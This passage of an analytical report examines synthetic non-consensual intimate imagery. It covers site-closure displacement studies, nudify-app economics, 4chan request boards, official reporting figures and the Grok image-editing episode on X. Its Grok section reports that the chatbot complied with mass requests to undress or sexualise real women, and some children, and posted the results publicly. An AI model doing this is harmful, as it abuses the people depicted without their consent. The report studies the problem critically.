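Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites. They treated the House vote and the closure as one event and counted weekly posts over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, 23 of them after the event. They gave two of the sites false names to avoid advertising them. Website A is a forum for sexual material with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes of well-known people. Website B is an older image site where users tag their own uploads. The third site is 4chan, an anonymous message board, where they counted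 posts in a section for adult requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86.1% asked for synthetic NCII. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, whom requesters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

A simple comparison of posts before and after the event would be misleading, because a whole site might be growing or shrinking for other reasons. They therefore used a method called synthetic control. It builds an imaginary version of the section for fakes out of other sections on the same site, such as those for webcam performers or amateur photographs, which the event should not have affected. The method gives each of these sections a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses the weights so that the mixture follows the fakes section as closely as possible before the event. If *Y* is the number of posts in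 the fakes section in a given week, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the numbers in the other sections, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their weights, then

difference = *Y* − (*w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + …)

The difference should stay near zero before the event. If it moves away from zero afterwards, the event is a possible cause.

The two researchers then repeated this for each of the other sections, as if the event had affected that section instead. For each section, they divided the average squared difference after the event by the average before it. If the fakes section has the largest of the 27 ratios, the *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is roughly the chance that a section picked at random would come first. Only ten boards on 4chan were suitable, so the *p*-value there could not fall below 0.1, however large the change was.

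| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference after the event | Rank of ratio | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
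| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months. The increases on 4chan and Website A are large compared with their average weekly volume over the whole period, which was about 10,000 posts on the 4chan board and 1,500 in Website A's fakes section. Celebrity posts on Website B fell, but chance could explain the drop. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event moved activity between platforms rather than suppressing it.

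The study gives good reason to doubt that the vote and the closure reduced synthetic NCII on these three sites, but it is much weaker evidence that they caused the increase. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House voted. Some users may have been following the bill, but they could hardly have foreseen that a service provider would cut off MrDeepFakes in May. March 16 was also a deadline for websites under Britain's Online Safety Act, and the result became stronger when the researchers moved the start of the event to that date. On 4chan, an incident took the whole site offline from April 14 to 25, so the weeks just before the vote were not normal. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, also tightened its rules that April.

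The fakes section might have outgrown its synthetic control even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open, because AI tools were getting better and easier to use throughout 2025. That would increase posts in a section for AI fakes but do little for a section of amateur photographs. On Website B, the only tag that clearly grew was "AI-generated", which covers anything made with AI and presumably includes many pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" tag, for pictures altered to look like someone else, shows no detectable effect.

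The increase also seems too large to have come only from MrDeepFakes makers moving elsewhere. MrDeepFakes had collected 43,000 videos in about 300 weeks, or some 140 a week, though the recent rate must have been higher. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week above the expected level. It also gained about 2,550 extra newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, compared with the 1,880 people who had uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. The figures are not directly comparable, because a post may contain a single picture and a contributor who posts every three months is counted more than once. But much of the growth probably came from people who had never made a video for MrDeepFakes, or from easier tools that let the same people post more.

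### Did the closure fail because fakes had become cheap?

The displacement in 2025 doesn't show that closing a hub fails because anyone can now make a fake. A successor to r/deepfakes opened within eight days of the 2018 ban, when making a good deepfake was still hard. Closures of sites that didn't depend on generative AI have also displaced activity. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two large sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018, after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits at offshore sites had increased significantly. Other researchers have found displacement after closures of extremist forums and drug markets on the dark web.

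If deepfakes are easier to make, more of the activity could still move elsewhere when a site closes. While deepfakes took skill, a hub supplied much of what a beginner lacked. Technical help made up 60% of the comments that Timmerman and colleagues collected from MrDeepFakes, and members could also find facesets and experts for hire there. Closing such a site makes deepfakes harder to produce and takes away an audience. People who use a tool that needs one photograph and no advice lose only the audience when a site closes, and they can easily find another.

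The number of makers matters in the same way. If 657 people post nearly all the videos, a law that frightens a few hundred of them could have a large effect. Frightening the same number would have little effect where hundreds of thousands of people can each make a fake in a minute. Some of the forum's makers seemed open to persuasion. When members asked in February 2024 about a possible federal ban, a staff member replied that it would be a chance to do something else with their life without feeling bad about quitting.

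The two closures fit this account, but only loosely. Two to three years after the 2018 ban, forum activity was still about a tenth of its former peak, whereas in 2025 activity on the remaining sites did not fall. However, r/deepfakes closed at the height of its publicity, and its members had no comparable forum to go to. In 2025, at least three other sites already carried this material, and Websites A and B each had more than five times as many contributors to the relevant sections as MrDeepFakes. A forum with large rivals is easy to replace, however hard it is to make a fake. Some of the technical help also moved. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found experienced 4chan users still coaching beginners after the closure.

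The study also does not measure the total. It covers sites that stayed open and has no weekly figures for what disappeared with MrDeepFakes, including the videos its makers would have gone on to produce. A skilled maker who quit in May 2025 would not appear in the data. Elaborate videos that took thousands of images and days of work could have declined even if quick fakes increased elsewhere.

### What happened after platforms had to remove images

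The study ended more than seven months before the removal duty began on May 19, 2026. Platforms must now take down an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' material, and a platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. When it began, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them.

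The FTC sent letters warning 12 websites that make fake nudes to "immediately come into compliance" or face legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). It based the letters on the duty to remove images on request, which would not oblige a site to stop producing them. In a September 23 alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC was still asking the public for complaints. It does not seem to have sued any platform under the removal duty by early December 2026.

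Prosecutors have gone further in enforcing the other half of the Act, the ban on publishing, which took effect in 2025. In June 2026 they seized two domain names used to publish hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including heads of state and journalists. Italian police had alerted the American authorities, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. This was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. NCOSE, a campaign group that had lobbied for the law, celebrated the seizure in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* as a sign that the authorities are enforcing it. The seizure does show that they are enforcing the ban, but it is little evidence of whether platforms remove images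 when victims ask.

Nobody seems to have repeated the weekly counts since May 2026, so the effect of the removal duty on the volume of fakes is unknown. It would probably differ between the three sites. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined them, Website A offered no formal way to request removal, and its servers and domain records pointed to Belize. Website B already kept a list of more than 700 models, publishers and sites that had asked it not to host their material. 4chan accepted requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request.

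The duty also depends on victims finding and reporting each fake, and a platform that removes one picture only has to look for identical copies. When a fake took days to make, a successful request destroyed days of somebody's work. If a replacement takes a minute, the victim may well spend longer on the request than the maker spends on the next picture.

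## Nudify apps that need one photograph

A nudify app is a website or phone app that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual picture. The user uploads the photograph and usually pays a small fee. Users don't have to collect thousands of images, buy a graphics card or ask a forum for help, as people making deepfakes on MrDeepFakes did. If the effort required had protected private people, these apps should have put many more of them at risk.

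### From thousands of pictures to one

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that produces realistic pictures from a written description. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people who misused it to make sexual fakes at first mostly depicted celebrities. Such models learn famous faces during training, but to depict a colleague or classmate, a user had to fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of pictures of that person.

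Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found models fine-tuned on as few as 20 pictures, whereas guides on MrDeepFakes had recommended at least 3,000. They also found tutorials that put the time needed at about 15 minutes on a good home computer. On the model-sharing site Civitai, they counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads. Of the 2,083 models of identifiable people they examined more closely on Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

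These are counts of models, and someone who downloads a model may make thousands of pictures with it or none. The pictures need not be sexual, though the makers had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy". Because Hawkins and colleagues searched by the "Celebrity" tag, they would have missed most models of private people, although one of the supposed celebrities had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Even this fairly technical method had attracted many occasional makers. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had uploaded only one model, while a single user had uploaded 975.

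Users of a nudify site don't have to do the fine-tuning either. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 such sites in July 2024. Nineteen generated the images automatically and charged between $0.06 and $1.00 an image at their cheapest paid tier, with a mean of $0.31. The other site had people operate the software for the customer and charged $20 an image, about 65 times that mean.

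Someone who wants a single picture pays more than six cents, because the sites mostly sell subscriptions or bundles of credits. Four sites charged a flat price averaging $16 a month. Eight offered free fakes but blurred or watermarked them. Gibson and colleagues uploaded no photographs, for ethical reasons, so they recorded what the sites advertised and could not judge how realistic the results were.

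Users of an automated site also don't have to explain to another person what they want. Half of the 20 sites stated that the person in the photograph must consent, but none checked. Fourteen asked users to confirm that they were adults. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, counted 163 nudify sites that people in Britain could open on April 1, 2026, and only two verified users' ages. It lists prices starting at $1 an image, so the sites don't seem to have become much cheaper since 2024.

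The fall from 3,000 pictures to 20 to one was not steady, since an easy undressing app called DeepNude already existed in 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion. It had more than 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. It could not produce pictures of men, because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. Medeiros and colleagues mention that activity on technical forums rose sharply after news coverage of such tools. If ease alone explains the later growth, it is unclear why that growth didn't come sooner. One reason may be that the early results looked poor. Realism and ease both improved after 2022, and it is hard to separate their effects.

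### Private people on 4chan

The best evidence about who appears in the fakes comes from 4chan's board for adult requests, which also grew after MrDeepFakes closed. A typical user posts an ordinary photograph of someone and asks for a sexual version, and another user may make it for free. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 3,661 threads from the board from January 27 to March 8, 2026. The threads contained 80,366 posts and 49,874 images and videos.

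Cui and colleagues used one program to find the sexual images and another to pick out those that AI had generated. They trained a third to recognise real photographs in which AI had altered only the clothed parts. This left 15,902 images. They added all 8,203 videos after finding that more than 98% of the 200 they checked by hand were AI-made sexual content. An AI model then sorted the 24,105 items by whether they showed a celebrity, which included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Private people appeared in 55.8% of the items, which Cui and colleagues contrast with 4.7% in earlier studies.

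The contrast exaggerates the change because the two percentages partly reflect differences between sites. The paper's abstract doesn't name the source of the 4.7%, but the earlier research the paper discusses covered MrDeepFakes, which banned fakes of private people, and model-sharing sites, where uploaders want a wide audience. 4chan has no such ban, and Cui and colleagues have no earlier count of the same board to show when private victims became common there. Their broader definition of a celebrity has the opposite effect, making the change look smaller. MrDeepFakes generally required 100,000 followers, so some people counted as celebrities in the 4chan study would not have qualified there.

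In a test on 100 images, the program that identified celebrities was right 88% of the time. If it makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, and the true share of private people is *p*, then

0.88*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*) = 0.558

and *p* is about 58%. In the worst case, where all the mistakes are celebrities whom the program failed to recognise, the true share is about 44%. That is still far above 4.7%.

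The procedure also doesn't confirm that the person in a picture exists, so an invented woman would be counted as a private victim. This is probably uncommon on a board where users post photographs of people they want to see undressed, but the paper gives no estimate.

The requests avoid most of this problem, because requesters usually post a photograph of the target or give a name. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests, and 74.8% were for private people. But requests will lean towards private people even if most users would rather look at celebrities, because users can usually find an existing fake of a famous actress but have to request one of a classmate.

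A comparison within the board is more useful than the 4.7%. Users had shared 864 sexual models that each depicted a particular person, and 98.6% of these depicted famous women, whose pictures are easy to collect. One widely fine-tuned model had produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the images of private people. Users can make videos from a single photograph, and 60.3% of videos showed private people, compared with 53.5% of images. These figures come from one board at one time, so law or audience can't explain the differences. The pattern fits the idea that the amount of source material a method needs determines who can become a victim, although a gap of seven percentage points is small for such an error-prone program.

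*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found that X users had used Grok to make sexual images of private people as well as public figures.

### The people who still do it for others

Skilled makers remain important on 4chan. Cui and colleagues counted 61 people who posted under a name and had contributed at least five fakes. Together they posted 4,981 items, or 20.7% of the total, and the most prolific posted 780. Requests peaked when this person opened a new thread. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, which helped others learn to make fakes themselves.

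The work was still less concentrated than on MrDeepFakes, where a few hundred people had posted nearly all the videos, but it is unclear by how much. About 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, so the other four-fifths of the fakes could have come from thousands of occasional makers or from a few dozen prolific ones who never used a name. If easier production draws in new makers, there should have been many newcomers, but this study can't show whether there were.

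It is odd that so many people asked for help, when most of them could have paid a nudify site about a dollar and had a picture within minutes. The board received about 410 requests a day, and the researchers could match a response to only 22.6% of them, though the true rate is higher because their matching relied on recognising faces. Perhaps requesters did not want to pay or leave a record of the payment, or thought a skilled person would do it better. Some may also have enjoyed the exchange, since a few providers asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester before they would help.

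In three days the 4chan board received more requests than members of MrDeepFakes had posted in more than five years. Makers on MrDeepFakes charged for their work and its rules excluded private individuals as targets, whereas a 4chan user can ask for a free fake and stay anonymous. The boards also differ in size, so price and embarrassment don't explain the whole gap. The gap is still very large, and the people making requests on 4chan had to do no more than upload a photograph.

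### What the surveys count

Researchers cannot learn from 4chan or the nudify sites how many people have become victims, but they have asked about it in several surveys. Flynn, Powell and colleagues, in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, cite an earlier survey by members of their team. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey of American teenagers and another of British teenagers. Renzella and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement*, surveyed school pupils before a workshop on AI.

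| Who answered | Share who said yes | What "yes" covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published in 2022 | 14% as victims, 8% as perpetrators | Making, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered nude or sexualised picture |
| American high-school students | 15% | Having heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school |
| British teenagers | 13% | Having "experienced" a sexual deepfake |
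| Pupils at an AI workshop | 10.1% of boys, 4.0% of girls | Having made a deepfake of any kind |

The 14% figure suggests that fakes of private people in the Photoshop years may have been less rare than the surviving records indicate. The researchers published it in 2022, so the respondents were mostly describing events from before Stable Diffusion came out. The question was broad enough to include crude pictures that fooled nobody and threats that nobody carried out. But even if only a quarter of these people had been victims of a convincing fake, that would be more than 3% of respondents.

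The figures for teenagers are no easier to interpret. Several hundred pupils in a school of 1,000 could report having heard of the same fake nude, so the 15% can't be the share who were victims. "Experienced" may include seeing a fake of a stranger. Renzella and colleagues asked about deepfakes in general, which would include a video of a friend singing. The difference they found between how many boys and girls made deepfakes could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067). All four surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether the problem has grown.

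School cases mostly become known through the news. Flynn and colleagues mention cases in Australia, Europe, Britain and the United States, all within about a year, in which the victims were schoolgirls and female teachers. These reports show that the abuse happens in many places, but they are a poor way to count it. One pupil can make fakes of dozens of classmates, and incidents that schools handle privately never appear in the news. Reporters also look harder for a kind of story once it has become familiar.

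### What the official reports count

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of the last increase came from Amazon's AI division, which sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after it found suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its data for training AI models. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company had obtained the data from outside sources and could not give details of where the material came from. The material may be mostly photographs that no AI had made or altered. The reports contained nothing that investigators could act on, and Amazon says it told NCMEC to expect this when it set up the reporting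 channel in 2024.

Amazon supplied 380,000 of the 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, points out that for six months the press and politicians misread the total as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images.

Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, still six times the 2024 total. More than 12,000 of these also concerned training data. More than 7,000 were about users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material, and more than 30,000 were about users who had tried to make it from an uploaded file. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* explains that the AI category also covers chats and other activity with some connection to AI. Companies have also been getting better at detecting and reporting such activity, which raises the number of reports even if offenders do nothing new.

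Other abuse never reaches NCMEC. The owners of a nudify site have little reason to report their customers, and when someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company monitors what they make. The figures also leave out adult victims. They are reasonable evidence that sexual misuse of AI involving children has increased, but not of how fast, and they don't count the people whose photographs were altered with nudify apps.

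The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online, reported a rise of 26,362% in realistic AI-made videos between 2024 and 2025, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues quote. The 2025 count was about 265 times the 2024 count, which must have been very low. The charity counts only the videos its analysts find, so the figure misses videos that people keep private and would rise if analysts searched harder. But more searching is unlikely to explain such a large increase, and the videos appeared just as video models became good enough to make them.

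### What the download figures count

For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates big technology companies, set up four phone accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. The researchers searched the two companies' app stores and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. The accounts could download 135 apps that undressed the woman in a photograph or put her into a sexual video or picture. Together, these apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

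The download total for the 135 apps overstates how many people have downloaded a nudify app, and it is almost no guide to how many fake nudes people have made. The search terms included "face swap", "AI photo editor", "AI video generator" and "AI kiss", so the 135 include general-purpose apps that people mostly install to edit holiday photographs or animate a picture. The total also covers each app's whole life, including any years before it could produce sexual images, and someone who installs three apps counts three times.

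It does reveal something about effort. Many people who have never looked for a nudify app already have software on their phones that can do the same thing. They don't have to find a website or enter a card number, and may not even think of themselves as people who use such tools. (Apple and Google both took action after the group contacted them.)

Visits to dedicated sites are a more direct measure of nudify use. ISD found that YouTube, X, Reddit, Facebook and other large social networks had sent more than 5.7 million visits to sites and apps with nudify tools. Not every visit produces a fake, because some visitors, including journalists and researchers, only look around.

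### Did ease bring in new makers?

Flynn and colleagues interviewed eight men and two women in Australia who had made and shared sexual fakes. Several stressed how simple it had been. One had "literally Googled it", found a website and put the picture in. Another said, "I was actually really surprised at how easy it was." Curiosity was a common reason, especially among those over 35, who had grown up without such tools.

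Some of their motives were slight. One man made fakes of male friends for their stag parties, and another did it to tease a friend. Two wanted revenge on a former partner. One of these two sent fakes of a female employee to WhatsApp groups at work after their relationship ended. He later said he was surprised at himself because he did not normally hurt people. His anger might not have lasted through weeks of learning to use face-swapping software.

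Other details fit the argument less well. Seven of the ten had also shared real intimate images of someone without consent, so most of them were willing to harm people even without an easy tool for making fakes. One man enjoyed his friends asking how he had done it. Difficulty was part of the attraction for him, and a picture that anyone can make in a minute might not have impressed anybody.

Ten volunteers can't represent all makers. A recruitment company found them among people willing to admit to the abuse, and they may have said "I was curious" because it sounds better than most other reasons. However, a survey of makers described in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* found similar motives. The most common reasons for making a sexual deepfake were to experiment with the technology and to show off. Only 22% of makers said they wanted to destroy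 the target's reputation. If these answers are honest, most makers had motives so weak that a few hours' work might have deterred them, although neither study asked them to make a fake by a method that took more effort.

Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of which depicts no real person. Three said they had also made sexual images of real people without consent. One had trained a model of a celebrity because nobody else had shared one, and said, "I was just experimenting." The researchers recruited from communities that forbid such images, and they expect that some participants did not admit to making them.

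Two of the others had refused requests from users or clients. One had built a tool that makes sexual images from written descriptions, and said that users most often asked for a feature to undress anyone in a photograph. He would not add it. Another turned down several paid requests for fakes of real people, including one from a man who wanted pictures of a relative, possibly his mother. A refusal like this no longer prevents the fake from being made, because the man can upload her photograph to a website where no one checks who she is.

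Some sellers also appear to be newcomers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* examined 593 offers of sexual AI services on Fiverr, a site where freelancers sell their work, and found that 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. A smaller share of sellers in other categories had joined that year. But 87.6% of the offers broke Fiverr's rules, and if the company keeps removing such sellers, those who remain will always look new. Joining Fiverr in 2025 also doesn't mean that someone learned the skill that year.

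Schoolchildren now make these fakes, which is some of the better evidence that easier tools have brought in new people. A 13-year-old is unlikely to have collected 3,000 pictures of a classmate and trained a face-swapping program, but the Tech Transparency Project's imaginary boy could download dozens of working apps, even with parental controls switched on. This evidence would be stronger with figures for the same age group from before 2022. Flynn and colleagues' interviews don't help, because they were open only to adults, and the participants were 22 to 53. In the survey their team published in 2022, younger people were already more likely to admit to such abuse.

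### Sexual video from one photograph

The argument that new capability is to blame is strongest for video. A face-swap took the body and movement from an existing video of a performer, but with newer models the user supplies one ordinary photograph and the software generates both. No ordinary customer could have bought this in 2020 at any price. A film studio might have made something similar with artists and months of work, but probably not from a single photograph, and no studio would have taken the job.

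By early 2026, videos made up 34% of the fakes that Cui and colleagues collected, and most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds. The Internet Watch Foundation's figures also jumped when the new models arrived, as the capability explanation predicts. One company charged about 17 times as much for a clip as for a picture, and making clips at home took a much more powerful graphics card. Users still made thousands of clips, and they targeted private people more often than they did with still images.

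A fake video may also do more harm than a fake still picture, because it is more convincing and harder for the victim to dismiss as a joke. If so, counting the two equally understates how much the new capability matters.

Still images, which a skilled retoucher could already make from one photograph, were 66% of the 4chan collection, and more than half of them showed private people. This suggests that video was not the main reason private people became targets, since otherwise the still images should have kept showing mostly celebrities.

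## Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Grok has been part of X since December 2024. Users can mention its account in a reply, and it answers publicly in the same thread.

On December 29, 2025, X added a feature that let users have Grok edit photographs other people had posted. Two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Over the following days users sent Grok an enormous number of requests to undress women, and some to undress children. On January 8–9, 2026, X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

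Making sexual fakes with Grok became much easier and then harder again within 16 days. Several other things changed at the same time, so the case is not a controlled experiment on the effect of friction.

### One reply instead of four steps

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study by three researchers at Delft University of Technology, divides the older way of making a sexual fake into four steps. The maker had to find a tool, such as a nudify app, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single public reply, because the tool was part of the site, the photograph was usually there already, and Grok posted the result in the thread.

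This removed the separate decision to publish, as well as some work. Someone who makes a fake with a nudify app can look at it, feel uneasy and delete it. A request to Grok's account for a picture was also a request to publish it, often under the target's own post, where she and her followers would see it.

Grok saved its users little effort. Nudify sites already worked from one photograph and charged about a dollar, so Grok spared users a web search, an upload and a payment, which together took perhaps five minutes. But a small saving can matter a lot when a task already takes little effort. On the hypothetical curve in the opening example, cutting the time from five minutes to thirty seconds would roughly triple the number of people making fakes.

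### Counting the images

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article, uses data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok posted on X. The count was 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. The daily average rose fourteenfold, to about 490,000 images.

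To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters analysed 525,000 images from January 1 to 7. One AI model picked out the images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, most likely showed women in a sexualised way.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8 and judged 65% to be sexualised. That share of the total is just over three million images, including some of men and children. In a sample this large, chance could move the 65% by less than one percentage point either way, so the gap between the two estimates must come mainly from what each one counted. The Center counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant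 to look sexual, which would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini.

Neither estimate is therefore a count of synthetic NCII. Some of the pictures may have shown invented people, or users who had asked Grok to edit their own photographs. The number of such pictures is unknown, but complaints from women who found altered pictures of themselves make clear that much of the material was abusive.

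The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Even if it classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The law professor Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and what the Center counted as sexualised images of children may not match the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

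The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or 85% of everything it posted. The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Oh's figures imply about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas the *Times* total averages about 20,000. Oh may have picked a quiet day or missed many of the images. Either way, Grok's account was publishing far more than the other sites. That doesn't mean it was making more than all the nudify apps, whose customers mostly receive their pictures in private. (The *Times* compares Grok's total with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes, but each of those could take days of work.)

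### Why 65% and 3% are not comparable

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, reports that about half of a sample of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal attire. It reports that the share was below 10% by January 13–14.

The Delft researchers collected their data later, from February 19 to March 27. X had refused them official access to its data, so they set up ten accounts and repeatedly sampled Grok's recent public replies. They collected two million conversations and were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 where a user seemed to have explicitly asked for a sexual or revealing image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.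 Without those, the share is 2.94%.

| Measured by | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Dec 25–Jan 1 | People in minimal attire | About 50% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29–Jan 8 | Anyone in a sexual position, underwear or swimwear, or sexualised with fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
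| AI Forensics | Jan 13–14 | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | Feb 19–Mar 27 | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people, with which Grok complied | About 3% |

The first five rows describe what was in the pictures, while the last depends on what the user asked for and how the picture changed. If someone posted a holiday photograph of herself in a swimsuit and asked Grok for a sunnier sky, AI Forensics would presumably count the result, but the Delft researchers would not. They would count a request to enlarge a clothed woman's breasts, which AI Forensics might not. So the fall from 65% to 3% does not show that abuse fell by 95%.

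The 3% figure is also uncertain. The AI model's figure was 5.3%, which one person's judgement reduced to 3.05%. Another 1,436 conversations were excluded because their images were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those had been sexual fakes, the share would be 5.8%. The sample omits requests that Grok refused without producing an image, so the study can't show how often the block worked. The study also has no figures from before the restrictions, and says that it can't establish a trend.

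The two AI Forensics figures are better for that purpose because they measure nearly the same thing at different times. At first there were about as many pictures of people in minimal attire as other pictures. By mid-January there was at most one for every nine others, so the ratio had fallen by a factor of at least nine.

### The fee and the block came too close together

A fee that deterred every kind of user equally would have reduced the number of images without changing the share that were revealing. That share fell sharply, so something must have affected requests for revealing images in particular. A filter is the obvious explanation, and AI Forensics takes the fall as a sign of new safeguards. But AI Forensics took its second measurement on January 13 and 14, and X announced its block only on January 14. X may have been tightening its filters before the announcement. Other possible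 explanations are that subscribers wanted different kinds of pictures than other users did, or that people had tired of the joke.

The fee probably reduced the total number of images more than the block did. Conger and colleagues say that the fee reduced it significantly, though the two-week burst might have faded somewhat anyway. Estimating each measure's effect would require daily counts of both kinds of picture from January 9 to 13, when the fee applied but X had not announced the block.

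The block seems to have worked against the requests it targeted. After January 14, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, a trend that Musk's picture had helped to start, although it still produced some other tight-fitting outfits. In the Delft sample, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear. Requests to make clothing more revealing (60.4%) or to put the person in a sexualised outfit (54.1%) were far more common. Many cases involved several such edits, each of which might pass a filter that checked it alone.

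The block also differed by country. X said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that was illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Mahima Kapoor, 2026). In principle, comparing countries would be a good way to test how much the law matters, because people had the same tool under different rules, but none of these studies gives separate figures for each country.

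### Was it the ease?

The images in Grok's public replies were no better than the fakes people could already get. Nudify sites sold full nudes, whereas Grok's account mostly showed people in swimwear, underwear or transparent clothes. So new capability does little to explain why there were so many of these images. Most people who asked Grok for them could have bought such pictures before, but presumably never had.

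It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the saving in effort and how much from publicity. The *Times* reporters' first nine-day period includes December 29 and 30, when the editing feature was already available. Even if Grok had posted all 311,762 of that period's images on those two days, that would be about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the later average. So the daily number of images at least tripled after the feature had arrived. New features often take a few days to catch on, which may explain some of the increase, but the obvious event in between was Musk's post, in which the site's owner demonstrated the feature.

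People also copied one another. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 abusive requests that users sent to Grok in one hour on January 7. More than half contained similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. The researchers had searched by keyword, which makes repetition look more common than it was. Still, anyone who saw a request and its result in a thread knew that the wording worked and could copy it. Copying was thus partly another way to save effort, since those who did it didn't have to work out what to ask for.

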